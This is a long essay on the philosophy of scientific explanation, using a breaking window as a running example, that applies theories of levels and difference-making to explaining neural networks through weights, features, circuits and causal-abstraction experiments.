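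Batterman uses a theorem from the physics of systems with many parts to argue that certain quantities, at scales between single atoms and bulk material, are natural kinds. Rice objects that biologists use the same modelling techniques where no such theorem is available and where there is little hope of showing that the variables are natural. A variable's success in a model is therefore weak evidence that it is a natural kind.

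### Contrasts and research aims

The facts can determine an explanation only once someone has asked a definite question. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question has an unstated part, its *contrast class*, a set of alternatives to the fact in question. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" has a different answer depending on whether it means why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away.

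The question about the window is just as ambiguous:

| Question | What makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Why is this pane broken rather than whole? | Someone threw a rock hard enough to break it |
| Why did this pane break rather than the one next to it, which an identical rock hit equally hard? | This pane had a longer crack |
| Why did it break in this pattern rather than another? | Where the rock hit, and where the cracks and weak bonds were |

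The throw doesn't answer the second question, because both panes received the same blow, so the obvious thing to cite is the crack. The answer to the third question includes the positions of particular cracks and bonds, which made no difference to whether the window broke. On the difference-making view, these positions become first-level explainers when the phenomenon changes from the breakage to its pattern. Skow's later theory doesn't allow quite the same conclusion, because a crack's position is a state, not an event. But the parting of bonds along *this* line rather than that one is an event, and the pattern consists in it, so it is a first-level reason on his theory too.

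The inquirer chooses the question, but this does not make explanation subjective. Anyone who compares the two panes and attributes the difference to the throw is still wrong. Woodward remarks that every theory of explanation has to be relative to what someone wants explained.

Van Fraassen gives the inquirer a larger role than this. On his account, the context also determines a *relevance relation*, which decides what sort of fact counts as an answer. He tells a story in which the length of a shadow explains the height of a tower, because the owner built the tower so that its shadow would fall on a certain spot. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he puts no limits on the relation, so an astrologer could choose one on which the positions of the planets explain a murder. The tower story doesn't require such freedom, since the owner's earlier plan explains the height and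 is an ordinary cause.

Angela Potochnik ties the choice of vocabulary to the aims of research. According to Rice, she holds that a model should include the variables that contribute to the causal pattern its audience is interested in, because this best promotes understanding. If a police officer and a glazier both ask why a window broke, the officer will want to hear about people and rocks, and the glazier about glass. Robertson and Wilson add that she rejects the whole framework of explanatory levels. Her view fits how scientists divide up their work, but it would be more controversial if it implied that a fact the audience doesn't care about isn't an explainer. A crack in the pane still made a difference to whether it broke, even if the officer has no use for that fact.

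Practical limits also affect the choice. The philosopher John Campbell prefers variables that we can currently manipulate. This would favour psychological explanations of behaviour, since we can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the right explanation would then change whenever somebody invented a new instrument, and that astronomers explain stars they can't manipulate. Rice thinks scientists are mostly constrained by the measurements, data and mathematics they have, which he calls the "tyranny of availability". He concludes that we should call a set of variables the best available, not simply the best. This is good advice about how confident to be, but it leaves open whether a best set exists.

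Franklin-Hall's own proposal, which she develops in other papers, is a trade-off between two criteria. A good explanation is abstract, so it contains little information, and it cites facts that would have led to the event in many different circumstances. "A rock hit the pane with a momentum above 2" does well on both counts. A list of atoms contains far more information and does hardly any better on the second. An abstract on medical explanation, *Variable Values*, describes both this account and proportionality as candidates for *objective* guides to choosing among causes. That description is fair if one can measure the amount of information without considering who is going to use it. The account still needs a way to weigh the two criteria against each other, and it is hard to see what fact about windows could supply one.

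### What people find explanatory

Many of these arguments appeal to judgements about which explanations are better, such as the judgement that an explanation that cites "red" is better than one that cites "scarlet". Psychologists have found that ordinary people often prefer more lower-level detail than philosophers recommend.

In 2008 Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues asked 81 people with no training in neuroscience to rate explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to 3. One of these findings was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know. Some of the explanations were sound. Others were circular, for example saying that people make mistakes about what others know. Half included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning. Circular explanations scored −0.73 on average without such a remark and 0.16 with one. The irrelevant remarks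 did not make the explanations more satisfying to experts in neuroscience.

Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor extended the design in 2016 to six fields, from physics to the social sciences. They again used sound and circular explanations, each with or without irrelevant information, which this time described smaller parts or more basic processes. People preferred the explanations with this information across the sciences, so the attraction is not limited to neuroscience. In 2024 Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and found a modest overall effect that varied a good deal between studies. The effect was stronger when the same people could compare versions with and without the neuroscience.

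Adding a remark about the brain can raise a circular explanation's ratings without making it any less circular. The feeling that a lower-level account fully explains a phenomenon is therefore poor evidence that it does. This removes one source of support for reductionism, though Kim's and Bickle's arguments don't depend on that feeling.

Defenders of abstraction have a similar problem. In 2017, Christos Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested whether people prefer explanations that omit details that make no difference, as Strevens's theory recommends. In several experiments, participants gave higher ratings to explanations with concrete details, and they often didn't mark an explanation down for including irrelevant ones. They did mark down a concrete explanation if it failed to convey the property that mattered. In the window example, such an explanation would give the rock's exact colour and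 shape without making clear that it was heavy or fast.

These results count against the claim that people *like* abstract explanations best. Testing whether the breakage depended only on the momentum being above 2 would require throwing rocks, not collecting ratings. The results also do not show that irrelevant details explain anything. As Skow points out, a good response to a question can contain more than the answer, and a participant who rates an explanation is rating the whole response. Participants may prefer a detailed response because the details make the speaker sound better informed. The details may also answer a different question from the one the experimenter had in mind, since people can ask "Why did it break?" with different alternatives in mind.

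Some newer experiments control what participants need the information for. In 2024 David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo reported six studies in which 2,364 participants compared causal models that drew finer or coarser distinctions. Their theory predicts that people will prefer the coarser model when it loses no information, and will accept a loss only if the missing information is irrelevant to the decisions they expect to make. The participants' choices fitted these predictions. The preference for detail in the earlier studies may therefore depend partly on the task. People who have to decide something seem to drop distinctions much as proportionality recommends, but which distinctions they can safely drop depends on both the decision and what actually affects its outcome.

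## Weights, neurons, features and algorithms as explainers of a neural network's behaviour

Anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read every number in it, whereas nobody can observe every bond in a pane of glass or every cell in a living brain. People still disagree about whether to explain a network's behaviour in terms of weights, neurons, features or algorithms, so a lack of low-level facts can't be the only reason for such disagreements.

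An *artificial neural network* is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the first list encodes a piece of text, and the last gives a probability for each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In between are layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function N. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*:

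activation = N(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b)

The x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant. N often replaces negative numbers with 0. With that N, weights of 2 and −1, and b at −0.5, inputs of 1 and 1 give an activation of 0.5, and inputs of 0 and 1 give 0. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after *training*. Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study weights and activations to find out how networks produce their outputs.

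### Why the model gave this reply

Suppose someone asks a language model, "What's the orange bridge in SF called?", and it replies, "The Golden Gate Bridge." An explanation of this reply might cite the prompt, activity inside the network, the model's weights, its training or the chips it ran on. The classification below uses Skow's definitions but is not his own.

The prompt's arrival is a cause, like the throw, so it is a first-level explainer. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends experiments that change a model's prompts and record its replies, because they study the model at the right level of abstraction and remain practical for large models. Such experiments could show whether the word "orange" mattered, but not what happened between the prompt and the reply.

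A *feature* is a pattern of activity in a network that seems to represent something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text in any language refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced the feature's activity far above its normal maximum, the model replied that it *was* the bridge. A feature that affects the output like this is a causal step between the prompt and the reply, so its activation is also a first-level explainer.

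A feature that merely accompanies the reply doesn't explain it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that researchers can often read a property off a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. Similarly, researchers can tell what kind of object people are looking at from activity in many parts of their visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how those people will categorize the object.

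A feature's activation usually consists in the activations of many neurons. If slightly different neuron activations would have amounted to the same feature and led to the same reply, List and Menzies's test counts the feature, not the exact activations, as the cause. The neuron activations consist in electrical changes in the chips. These changes ground the reply, so Skow's theory counts them as first-level, but on the difference-making view they are mostly irrelevant, since other chips running the same program would nearly always give the same result. Rounding can create exceptions. A computer may store 1/3 as about 0.333333343, and small errors like this could determine which of two almost equally probable tokens the model produces.

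*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the *model*, which only returns probabilities, from the *system* around it, which turns them into text. Suppose the model gives "Golden" a probability of 97% and "Bay" (the name of another bridge in San Francisco) 3%, and the system draws one at random. If "Bay" comes up, the prompt and the weights explain why it had a 3% chance, but the draw explains why the reply named the Bay Bridge this time. The paper defines mechanistic interpretability as explaining the model, so even a complete mechanistic explanation would leave some replies partly unexplained.

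| Fact | Kind of fact | By Skow's 2016 theory | By his 2018 theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sent this prompt | cause | first-level | first-level |
| The bridge feature became active and affected the reply | cause | first-level | first-level |
| The random draw picked "Golden" | cause | first-level | first-level |
| The chips underwent certain electrical changes | ground | first-level | first-level |
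| The weights had these values | standing condition | both levels | second-level only |
| Networks of this design compute outputs by these equations | law, or something like one | second-level only | second-level only |
| Training gave the weights these values | earlier cause of the standing condition | first-level | unsettled |

### Are the weights like oxygen or like a law?

The table treats the weights like the oxygen around a match, but one could also treat them like a law, because they are the same for every prompt and, together with the network's equations, determine which probabilities the model would return for any prompt. If the weights are like a law, they are only second-level explainers on both of Skow's theories. They explain why the prompt led to this reply, but not the reply itself. If they are like oxygen, the 2016 theory also counts them as a reason for the reply.

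The weights are more like oxygen than like the laws of mechanics. Those laws hold for every pane, whereas these weights belong to one network and engineers can change them. Two networks of the same design can reply differently to the same prompt because their weights differ, just as two panes can respond differently to the same blow because one has a longer crack. To find out what the weights are, one has to examine the particular network, as one would examine a pane for cracks. The network's equations are a better candidate for a law, because they describe how outputs depend on inputs and weights, much as Griffith's relation describes how strength depends on crack length.

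Still, the weights contribute far more to the reply than oxygen does to a flame. The words "Golden Gate" don't occur in the prompt, so the link between an orange bridge in San Francisco and that name must come from the weights. Skow's levels don't rank explainers by importance, so calling the weights a second-level explainer doesn't imply that they matter less. On his account, they can be the most informative part of a good response without being a reason why the reply occurred.

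If the phenomenon is the model's *capacity* to name the bridge, the weights become first-level explainers, because they ground that capacity as the cracks ground the pane's brittleness. Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* describes a related proposal by the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey, who wants to divide a network's weights into components that each implement one piece of what the network has learned. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, for example, removing the component responsible should not change any output unrelated to the sky. On this proposal, components are basic and features are secondary, because features are just the properties of inputs that activate particular components. That order makes sense for explaining what a network can do, but explaining one reply still requires knowing what was active at the time.

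Training raises the same difficulty for Skow's 2018 theory as the scratch that started the crack did. A model typically starts with random weights and acquires its later ones through a long series of updates (Trott 2026, *How a model got its weights*), and the reply depended on some of those updates. Skow's 2016 theory avoids the difficulty, so networks are one more reason to prefer the earlier theory.

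### A chip with every transistor on record

Others had complete data about a complicated system before interpretability researchers did. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied common methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this map runs the original software and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

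Engineers already know how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The unit that does this is made partly of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would produce an account like this.

They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations that have no special connection with any game, but someone who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude from these results that it contained "Donkey Kong transistors".

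The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how the chip works but reveal little about how it processes information.

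The Donkey Kong finding correctly showed that the transistor made a difference, since without it that game would not have started and the other games would have. But it did not show what the transistor does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal *relevance* and causal *role*, and give an example from songbirds. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird immediately sings worse, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so it could not show what the region itself contributes. Neural networks pose the same difficulty, because later parts of a network can partly compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one.

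*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson to AI, arguing that the microprocessor study had enough data but no prior theory of which structures perform which computations. Jonas and Kording similarly say that if they could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. Their study does not show that low-level data can never lead to an explanation, because they tried a limited set of methods, and only while three games were starting up. They suggest that removing transistors might have been more revealing if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs freely, which helps, but they have no blueprint to check their conclusions against.

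### Between the arithmetic and the task

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers know a network's weights and equations exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still do not understand how the network generalizes to new cases. To explain that, they have to posit features and look for evidence of them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place matrix multiplication (matrices here are tables of weights) at Marr's implementation level and look for explanations at his algorithmic and computational levels.

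Marr's levels do not fit language models neatly. One could reserve the implementation level for the chips and count the trained network, including its arithmetic, as an algorithm. But the procedure that trains the network is also an algorithm, and quite a different one. At the computational level, the model's task might be to predict the next token, to follow instructions or to write the code for a particular website. The levels are still useful for separating questions, but the phrase "at the algorithmic level" is too vague unless the writer specifies the algorithm and the task.

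Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that current accounts of language models fall short at the algorithmic level. One common account treats the models as text predictors and explains their abilities by the training objective and the statistics of the data. Another treats them as collections of *circuits*, groups of connected components that carry out particular operations. A third describes them in psychological terms. Kelly thinks that the first doesn't describe what training produced, the second doesn't show how the parts form a whole, and the third describes the whole but gives no mechanism. A *middle-level theory* would connect them. Kelly compares developing one to the work of Sadi Carnot, who determined what any theory of heat engines would have to explain before statistical mechanics existed.

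*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives some support to the complaint about circuits. It reports that current methods typically explain only a narrow range of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Kelly proposes that language models are systems of "representational compression", which keep the statistical structure of texts but lose the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. This may describe well what kind of system they are, but it is too general to explain why a model answered "Golden Gate" rather than "Bay".

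The three pictures disagree partly about facts, though Kelly says they disagree only about levels of description. If a model only counted which words tend to follow which, researchers should not find a feature inside it that responds to the same bridge in several languages and controls what the model writes about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz rely on findings like this, which they sort into three tiers. At the lowest tier, features link different descriptions of one thing. At the middle tier, connections between features store facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest tier, a compact circuit can replace many separate facts with a general rule.

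Beckmann and Queloz cite *grokking* as a sign that networks can reach the top tier. A network in training first memorizes its examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, it abruptly starts to get the new ones right, and its internal complexity usually falls. It answers the original examples correctly before and after the change, but it first retrieves those answers and later works them out, so the explanation of them changes. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorized fragments and crude shortcuts persist alongside the better mechanisms, so two replies from the same model may need explanations at different tiers.

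*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) mentions explanations of grokking based on slowly learned features, a dense subnetwork that dominates before grokking occurs, and an abrupt shift in the distribution of weights. It suggests that these may describe different aspects of one process. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) offers a way to compare such explanations, classifying them by level of organization, mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalize. For example, an explanation of how a circuit computes an answer and one of how training produced that circuit cover different periods, so both could be right. But explanations at different levels can still conflict, and if two of them predict different results from the same change to the network, at least one is wrong.

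### How much detail an explanation of a network needs

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, ask whether artificial networks can explain how the brain recognizes objects, and propose a limit on how abstract a mechanistic model may be. Their main requirement is that a model be *runnable*, meaning that it can take the same kind of input as the real system, including untried examples, and produce the behaviour in question. Among runnable models, they favour the least detailed one that still contains what matters to the capacity and predicts the behaviour. A diagram with one box for each brain area is too coarse because it cannot take a photograph and produce an answer. How much detail is needed also depends on the capacity being explained. A model that matches people's average accuracy may omit details that a model of their error on each picture must include.

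Besides running, a mechanistic model must have parts that correspond to parts of the system. A seven-layer network can reproduce the responses of a single brain cell, but Cao and Yamins don't count it as a mechanistic model of the cell, because its layers match nothing inside the cell. Networks that learn to categorize images do better as models of the visual system. After a linear transformation, activity in their later layers predicted about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

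Some uses of models don't need this correspondence. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that language models can explain how something is *possible*. For example, even if a model's parts are nothing like a child's brain, researchers can use it to test the claim that nobody could acquire a language without innate knowledge of it.

For explanations of neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt runnability and add a strict form of correspondence. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A table listing the model's output for every prompt would be behaviourally faithful but would not explain how the model works.

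They also hold that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for "One True Decomposition". Like Craver, they think that a mechanism is always *for* some phenomenon and that mechanisms contain further mechanisms, so no single level is the mechanistic one. The most useful decomposition depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception.

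The two positions are closer than they look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on its purpose, since a rough account may be enough for steering a model but not for guaranteeing that it is safe. They could allow many useful summaries and still insist that all of them describe one underlying structure. Williams and colleagues would object that the network's structure may support several decompositions that divide it in different ways, with no single decomposition underlying them. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test for each phenomenon, an approach that doesn't require accepting either view in advance.

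Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature". It can mean a pattern of activity in the network, which they call the *vehicle*, or what that pattern represents, which they call its *content*. The vehicle affects later layers and so causes the reply. The content, in this case a bridge in California, does nothing inside the network, but it would be hard to explain why the pattern leads to a *correct* answer without mentioning it.

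### "Only" matrix multiplication and "only" next-word prediction

A language model applies the function N, or some other non-linear step, between matrix multiplications. Without such a step, a network would gain no power from having many layers, because multiplying by one matrix and then another has the same effect as multiplying by a single matrix, just as doubling and then tripling a number is the same as multiplying it by six. So the claim people sometimes make, that a language model only multiplies matrices, is false if taken literally.

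The statement that the network only does arithmetic is true but explains very little. A network with random weights does the same kind of arithmetic and produces gibberish, so the arithmetic can't account for the difference between gibberish and "The Golden Gate Bridge". Adding the actual weights produces a description that runs, as Cao and Yamins require, but this is a complete copy of the network and doesn't identify the few facts that mattered to this reply. Putnam objected to describing the peg by its particles for the same reason. As Sober's answer to Putnam suggests, such a description may still explain the reply, but it explains too much.

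Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" has the opposite fault, because it contains too little detail to run. It describes what training rewarded but not how the model does it. Kelly compares it to calling a river just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. Kelly accepts that the training objective explains why language models in general tend to prefer a probable continuation to an accurate one, and why they perform worse on unusual tasks. But the objective poorly explains why a model gave one particular reply rather than another.

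The word "only" adds the claim that no other description of the model is correct or useful. Kelly, following the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, calls this inference the *deflationary fallacy*. Even Kim's exclusion argument would not support it, because if a feature's activation is identical to a certain pattern of numbers, then by Kim's reasoning the feature has all the causal powers of those numbers.

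A more careful sceptic can drop the "only" and make a claim about the algorithm. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a language model reproduces a probable explanation rather than reasoning its way to the best one. This could be true of a particular model and a particular question. But it doesn't follow from the model's outputs being probabilities, since a system could arrive at its probabilities by memory, by crude shortcuts or by working through the problem. Deciding between these requires evidence about what happens inside the model, or about how its answers change when the problem changes.

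Rejecting the "only" also does not establish that a model has beliefs or desires. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that even perfect access to a model's internals would settle that. If researchers found a pattern of activity that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, the pattern might be a belief or what philosophers call *acceptance*, which means relying on a claim for some purpose without necessarily believing it. Either would affect what the model writes. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because acceptance can vary with the practical stakes, while belief should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test how a model behaves across many situations as well as examine its activations.

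## Experiments on whether a network has one correct explanatory vocabulary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that every network has a unique ideal explanation. If so, only one algorithm and one set of features should pass a good enough test for a given network. Researchers have run such tests, mostly on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Many explanations usually pass, though for different reasons, and some of the extra ones fail when the test is made stricter.

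### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it first computes x + y and then adds z. Correct answers don't support this claim over its rivals, because the network could just as well add y and z first. The claim is about *causal abstraction*, a relation between a simple model, such as this two-step algorithm, and a detailed system, such as the network. It holds when changing something in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input:

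1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The sum of the first two numbers is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity that supposedly stands for x + y, which should now be 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace that activity with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

A single success proves little, because the output would also be 12 if the activity stood for y + z. The network would then add the 11 from the second run to the 1 from the first. Taking the inserted value from a run on (10, 0, 0) separates the two hypotheses, since the original one predicts 13 and the y + z one predicts 1. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the algorithm predicts the output, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

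The same procedure can test for conditional irrelevance in Woodward's sense. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (0, 9, 6) both make x + y equal to 9. If inserting the value from either run gives 12, the output depends on the sum and not on which two numbers produced it.

Step 2 hides a choice, because someone has to decide which activity stands for x + y. Write t for x + y, and suppose the network has two neurons with these activations:

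h₁ = 2t − z

h₂ = 2z − t

The output is h₁ + h₂, which equals t + z. On (1, 2, 3) both activations are 3, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 12 and 3. If one neuron stood for t, copying its activation from the second run into the first would change t from 3 to 9 and give an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the first neuron's activation gives 15 instead, and copying the second's gives 6, so neither neuron stands for t. But the weighted sum (2h₁ + h₂)/3 always equals t, and (h₁ + 2h₂)/3 always equals z. Raising the weighted sum for t to 9 while keeping the one for z at 3 makes the activations 15 and −3. The output is then 12, so the network passes the test when the explanatory vocabulary consists of these weighted sums, though it fails when the vocabulary consists of single neurons.

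### What it takes to carry out an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a physical system carries out an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. Their general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed system (the network), H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on L. The function ω maps i to an intervention on H, and τ maps states of L to states of H. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome with τ should therefore give the same result as translating the intervention with ω and running the algorithm under it.

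Their argument depends on treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. Like Woodward, they think a causal explanation answers questions about what would happen if things were different and shows how to control the outcome. An algorithm that meets the condition does both, because all its predictions about changing one of its steps also hold for the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an earlier paper on the theory, adds a practical motive by warning interpretability researchers against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

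Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Two squares and two smiling faces count as alike, and so do a square with a circle and a smile with a frown. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues build by hand a small network that does this. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0. The two activations are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the two neurons together represent the first comparison.

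In one network that learned the task by training, researchers searched for groups of neurons that matched the two comparisons and found none. They identified both comparisons after rotating the axes they used to describe a layer's activity, which replaced single neurons with weighted sums of neurons, much as in the example of h₁ and h₂. The definition therefore allows a *translation* of the network into new variables, provided the translation loses no information.

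The main question for this account is how much translation to allow. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept any translation, and they give an example that shows how permissive this is. One gate in their example circuit compares the first pair of objects, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No gate compares the second pair, but one can work out the result of that comparison from the values of the other two gates, so under a suitable translation the circuit carries out the two-comparison algorithm. But to change the first comparison without changing the second, an experimenter has to rewrite the gate that produces the answer rather than just set a value. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the algorithm.

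### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any translation is acceptable, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
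- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each layer keeping inputs distinct. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore link every pattern of activity to the input that produced it, and so to whatever the algorithm would do with that input. The mapping can then pair each intervention with a pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires. This makes the network appear to implement the algorithm, although the mapping performs the computation.

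To test whether mappings that provably exist can also be found, Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. The simplest used single neurons, the second used weighted sums of neurons (*linear* mappings), and the third was itself a neural network (*non-linear* mappings). They first tried the mappings on the task with two pairs, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Linear mappings fitted the two-comparison algorithm noticeably worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With non-linear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. Non-linear mappings also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

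They repeated the experiment on Pythia, a family of small language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text stops after "Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for completing it finds the name that appears twice and outputs the other. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned to complete such sentences correctly. Yet non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to get the sentences right around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start. The linear mapping's score rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

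Another experiment used networks whose algorithms the researchers already knew. Sutter's group trained two networks to work out "p and q, or q and r", each using a different procedure. One procedure evaluates "p and q" and "q and r" separately, and the other evaluates q and "p or r". The group then scored both procedures on both networks.

| Procedure the network uses | Mapping | Score for that procedure | Score for the other procedure |
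|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | non-linear | about 100% | almost the same |
| q, "p or r" | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| q, "p or r" | non-linear | 100% | 100% |

The linear mapping identified the right procedure both times, while the non-linear one did not distinguish between the two. This is good evidence that a perfect score means little when the mapping is unrestricted. It also suggests that linearity is a sensible restriction, but linearity is an added assumption about how networks store information, and it doesn't hold for all of them. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encode a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activity and its identity in the pattern's direction. They know of no similar case in a large pretrained language model.

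Sutter and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't rely on linearity. In the main experiment, the sentences used to train a mapping differed from those used to score it, but the same names could occur in both. When the two sets had no names in common, even complex mappings failed on the untrained model with 410 million weights, so their earlier apparent success on that model had probably depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping still fitted perfectly and the linear one fitted fairly well. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a network that does the task from one that doesn't, though only for one task and one model size.

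Geiger and colleagues rely on the same distinction in their reply to the theorem. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms in their minimal sense, but argue that not every implementation explains something. Suppose a child uses the two-comparison algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can predict from the algorithm that the child will succeed with shapes and arrows too. An alignment tailored to the old examples gives no reason to expect this.

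This is a version of Franklin-Hall's variables problem, in which oddly built variables pass every formal test. The reply partly answers it because, although researchers choose which new cases matter to them, the network's behaviour determines whether an explanation predicts those cases correctly. But two algorithms could both keep predicting correctly, so the reply does not guarantee that only one explanation will pass.

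### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found too many explanations even without using elaborate mappings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, they listed the circuits inside the network that could compute XOR without the rest of it. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In the second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and they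 could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search skipped the densest circuits. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

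These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because some of the explanations differ only in notation. For one network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and list the 4 that fit. One amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "not (both or neither)". These two assign the same distinctions to the same neurons and differ only in which value is labeled 1. The other two, which include a redundant check, differ from each other in the same way.

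Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. In one circuit, a neuron receives input from two others, which stand for "not both" and "neither". Under one interpretation the receiving neuron computes OR, and under another it copies "not both". These interpretations differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can produce. An experimenter could force this combination by setting the "not both" neuron to its activity on the input (1, 1) and the "neither" neuron to its activity on (0, 0), so a stricter causal test could decide between the interpretations.

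The test for circuits also shows only that a circuit can compute XOR without the rest of the network, not that the whole network relies on it. Many of the 85 circuits may be backups, like the grandmother in Strevens's example, who stood by with a second cannonball while the prince broke the jar.

Some real disagreements remain, for instance about which neurons carry out a step. This is partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell between one gate and four, but did not fall significantly after that. A bigger network can still have many explanations. In one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

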